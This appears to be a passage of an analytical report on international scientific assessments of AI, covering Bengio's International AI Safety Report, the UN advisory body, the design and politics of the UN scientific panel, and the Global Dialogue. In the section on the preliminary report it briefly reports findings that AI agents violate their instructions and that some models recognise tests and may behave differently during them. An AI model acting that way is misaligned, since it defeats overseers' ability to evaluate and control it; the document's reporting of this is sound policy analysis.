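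Reliance on the United Kingdom is the more practical worry, because a single government could end the project by withdrawing its support. The UK government commissioned the report, owns the copyright and runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, although Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, now shares that work. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that no government or company influenced the content, and no public evidence contradicts this.

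The design also depends heavily on Bengio, who has the final say on the text. He has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a view that other leading researchers reject. His choice of contributors offers some protection against bias. Two well-known critics of catastrophic predictions, both from Princeton, worked on the 2026 edition, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer.

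The hardest objection to answer is that governments have not committed themselves to anything in Bengio's report because they did not approve it. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council amend and approve the text by a two-thirds majority, to encourage "political buy-in". The members of Bengio's panel are only supposed to promote the findings at home, which is a weak substitute. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he argues that coordination between countries can be informal and that summits help it along. That is true, but a minister can ignore an informal understanding without consequence.

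In return, the report can be published quickly, and governments cannot veto its contents. Bengio's team could hardly have published two updates in six weeks if 30 governments had needed to agree on every line.

### The United States and the next edition

The 2026 edition tested that protection, because the United States did not back the report. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, and the country is not among those that nominated panel members. The US government has not explained why. The refusal fits a wider change of policy. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit. A month after the summit, the US standards agency NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community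 Align on AI Safety?*.

Under the IPCC's procedure, an American objection could have delayed or weakened the summary, but here it only changed the list of countries backing the report. The loss still matters, because the country where most of the leading developers are based no longer endorses the report's account of what their systems can do.

No date or chair has been announced for a third edition, though the British government's website directs readers to the report's own site for "future reports". The government has promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of one. Bengio also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, whose next annual report is meant to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila (2026).

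## The UN advisory body and the UN scientific panel

The UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs grew out of the UN advisory body, a temporary group of experts. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, first proposed the group in 2020, the year GPAI launched, and convened it on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened. The UN chose the group's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

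The UN group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The members wanted a scientific panel on AI, partly because they thought existing international work left out most of the world.

### The 118 missing countries

To show this, the advisory body examined seven efforts outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies
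- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention
- GPAI's ministerial declaration of November 2022
- the G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit

The UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

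Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all the texts, which was almost inevitable because one of the texts was the G7's own. The figure of 118 countries that were party to none is more informative, but it also depends on the choice of texts. The advisory body left out UN agreements, including UNESCO's Recommendation, which 193 states had adopted. Counting it would have reduced the figure to almost zero.

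The count is still fair evidence about GPAI, because a partnership that admits each new member by consensus was unlikely to bring in 118 countries soon. The summits had wider attendance but less steady support. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement.

### What the advisory body proposed

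The advisory body recommended an independent panel of 30 to 50 experts, who could be nominated by states or nominate themselves. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also produce quarterly digests on useful applications in fields such as health and farming, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

A policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year and could discuss the panel's reports. The advisory body compared this arrangement to the link between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, but warned that no existing panel was a perfect model for AI.

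Under the plan, the panel would "partner with and build on" research by GPAI and the OECD and use the International AI Safety Report, which then existed only in an interim version. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) had similarly counted GPAI among several "promising mechanisms" for exchange between scientists and policymakers. Both descriptions were generous, since GPAI's experts mostly ran applied projects. The advisory body did not offer GPAI a seat on the panel, so in practice the partnership would have meant reading GPAI's publications and using whatever helped.

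### Negotiating the design

UN member states included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led talks on the details. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls these talks "arduous".

The first draft, from March 2025, had two tiers. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the reports, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people serving in their personal capacity. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested replacing the committee with a council of 40 states. This was the Oxford plan, under which governments could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. States dropped the second tier from the resolution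 they adopted.

| | Advisory body, September 2024 | First draft, March 2025 | Oxford proposal, April 2025 | Adopted design, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 to 50 | 20, plus an advisory committee of 40 | 15 to 20, plus four working groups | 40 |
| Who chooses them | States and candidates make nominations | Secretary-General appoints the 20; General Assembly elects the 40 | Secretary-General proposes; council of 40 states approves | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints |
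| Who controls the text | The panel | The 20 experts | The council of states | The panel |
| Regular output | Annual report and quarterly digests | Annual report | Annual report and working group reports | Annual report, with optional briefs |

Morse and colleagues wanted governments to have influence over the report, but their main expert committee would have excluded anyone with current ties to industry or government. By contrast, the adopted design gives governments no say over the text and allows people from the private sector to be members if they disclose their interests.

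The Oxford plan would also have given the United States a way to record its objections. It proposed a norm of including the leading AI countries on the council, on the grounds that leaving them out would badly damage the panel's credibility. An American delegate could not have blocked a report alone but could have added a dissenting footnote. Under the adopted rules, a government's main opportunity to object is the vote on who the experts are.

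### From consensus to a recorded vote

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the AI panel and the Global Dialogue, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States did not ask for a vote, although it was willing to oppose another text alone. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

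An open call for experts ran from 25 September to 31 October and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The United Nations' FAQ on the panel lists expertise as the first criterion, followed by a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by states. No country may have more than two members. Guterres selected 19 women and 21 men, including two people from the United States and two from China.

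The General Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list on 12 February 2026 because the United States had asked for a recorded vote. It appointed the 40 experts for three years by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States had raised much the same fear about GPAI before 2020.

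The charge fits the panel poorly because the panel can only assess research, not make rules. It applies slightly better to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy, but the Dialogue cannot regulate anything either. The United States was the only GPAI member to vote no. Canada, Australia, South Korea and the EU countries joined a statement welcoming the panel.

Uruguay's delegate argued for the panel on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, saying that these countries need impartial scientific advice to build their own technology, manage risks and design policies. In the full statement (Group of 77, 2026), the bloc also asks for affordable finance, technology transfer and better access to data. China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", though a scientific panel can describe a shortage of computing power in poor countries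 but can do little to relieve it.

The United Kingdom supported the panel but asked its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The request was sensible because readers need the procedures to judge how far members agreed on a statement, and the IPCC already publishes its rules for each stage of a report. Ukraine also backed the panel but abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the expert nominated by Russia, who, it said, had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

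### The preliminary report

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Its first findings came out on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for that month, but the first comprehensive report is now due in 2027.

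The panel warns above all that safeguards are not keeping up with AI capabilities. It writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own products, and governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

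The report's seven chapters of findings run from science and health to children's safety, and several concern problems that affect poorer countries most. For example, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. On jobs, the panel cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. Given this conflicting evidence, it rightly concludes that researchers cannot yet describe the overall impact.

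The panel also covers bias and privacy, though often in a paragraph or two, and mentions copyright only in passing. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy.

The advisory body had named AI in armed conflict among the subjects that some regions cared about and the major initiatives neglected. Those regions are represented on the UN panel, but resolution 79/325 limits it to "the non-military domain", so it cannot take up military uses of AI.

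The panel's 40 members describe the text as a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. The advisory body had used nearly the same formula. This approach lets a large group publish quickly, but it hides who disagreed and about what, even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The findings need no approval from the UN or any government.

The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary puts the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 at over 60%, while the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. The panel also strays from its promise not to prescribe policy. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a "promising option". These suggestions are mild, but the UN hosts the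 panel, so recommending a UN platform makes the American charge of overreach easier to repeat.

### GPAI under the wrong name

The passage on the UN platform also lists the places where such talks already happen: the AI summits, some large conferences, standards bodies, the network of AI safety institutes, an industry forum and an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership". No body has that name. The panel almost certainly means GPAI and has expanded the initials wrongly. It considers all these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

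GPAI can fairly be called "partial" but not "ad hoc", since it has a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. The panel uses the OECD's research, including its database of AI incidents and its assessment of how 23 countries deal with disinformation. It has therefore partly carried out the advisory body's idea of building on work from Paris, but mainly by using the OECD's own publications.

Ressa drew a similar contrast with other forums when she told member states, "It's not a summit. It's not a communiqué," according to a United Nations transcript. She also called the panel the world's first standing independent scientific body on AI. That is true if "standing" means having a lasting mandate from an intergovernmental organisation, which the older International AI Safety Report lacks.

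### Two assessments with one chair

The panel draws heavily on the International AI Safety Report. It credits the 2026 edition for the idea of an "evidence dilemma" and cites it on the weakness of company safety tests and on AI systems whose behaviour departs from human goals. Bengio led both the panel and the report, so their agreement on these points should not count as two independent findings.

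Before the UN panel existed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, an August 2024 paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, proposed dividing the work between the UN and another organisation. It drew on the example of climate change, where a shared scientific understanding was an important first step towards joint action. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on the broad policy questions, even if that took longer. The other organisation would rely on academic experts to assess the extreme risks of powerful AI on a shorter schedule, and its work could feed into the UN's. An article on the OECD's site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, also sets out this plan.

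The division between the UN panel and the safety report has only partly happened. The UN panel is broader, and the safety report did become narrower and faster. But the UN panel is a second group of independent experts rather than a place where governments agree on the science, and it has not been slow. It covers loss of control and cyberattacks as well as schools and farming, and it has the same chair as the safety report. The UN adds a wider choice of experts, a mandate from the General Assembly and a regular audience of governments.

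Morse and colleagues had suggested a more formal link. They proposed making the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs the safety report's secretariat, vice-chair of a UN working group on capabilities and risks, so that the two reports could merge if everyone wanted. At present the most visible link is Bengio, but he might leave either post, and the panel's members serve only until February 2029.

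In some respects, both groups face a harder task than climate scientists do. Morse and colleagues point out that most scientific panels work in fields where knowledge changes slowly, and that AI covers a wider range of issues than any traditional panel has handled. The preliminary report adds that private companies hold much of the evidence and that AI systems may act differently when they are being tested.

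### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as the place where the panel presents its annual report. All UN member states can take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The UN scheduled the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The preliminary report was on the agenda, and more than 30 of the panel's members were due to attend. Governments had five days to read the report between its publication and the session, which is very little time for a small ministry with no AI specialists.

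The panel promised to consider the results of the Geneva meeting and to accept new tasks from member states. It also planned shorter briefs on single subjects, starting with the environment, child safety and whether existing AI rules are effective. Member states can therefore influence what the panel studies next, but they cannot change what it has already written.

The UN scientific panel is more closely linked to the Dialogue, its political audience, than the International AI Safety Report is to the summits, because the same resolution created both the panel and the Dialogue. The link is still much weaker than the IPCC's link to the climate treaty talks. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a forum for sharing practices and building common understanding, with no power to regulate or enforce.

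On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The panel could supply the evidence for such a framework, but its mandate does not include oversight, so governments would have to set that up separately. They would have to do so over the objections of the United States, which hosts about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, according to the panel. The panel's next report is due six months before Guterres's deadline.
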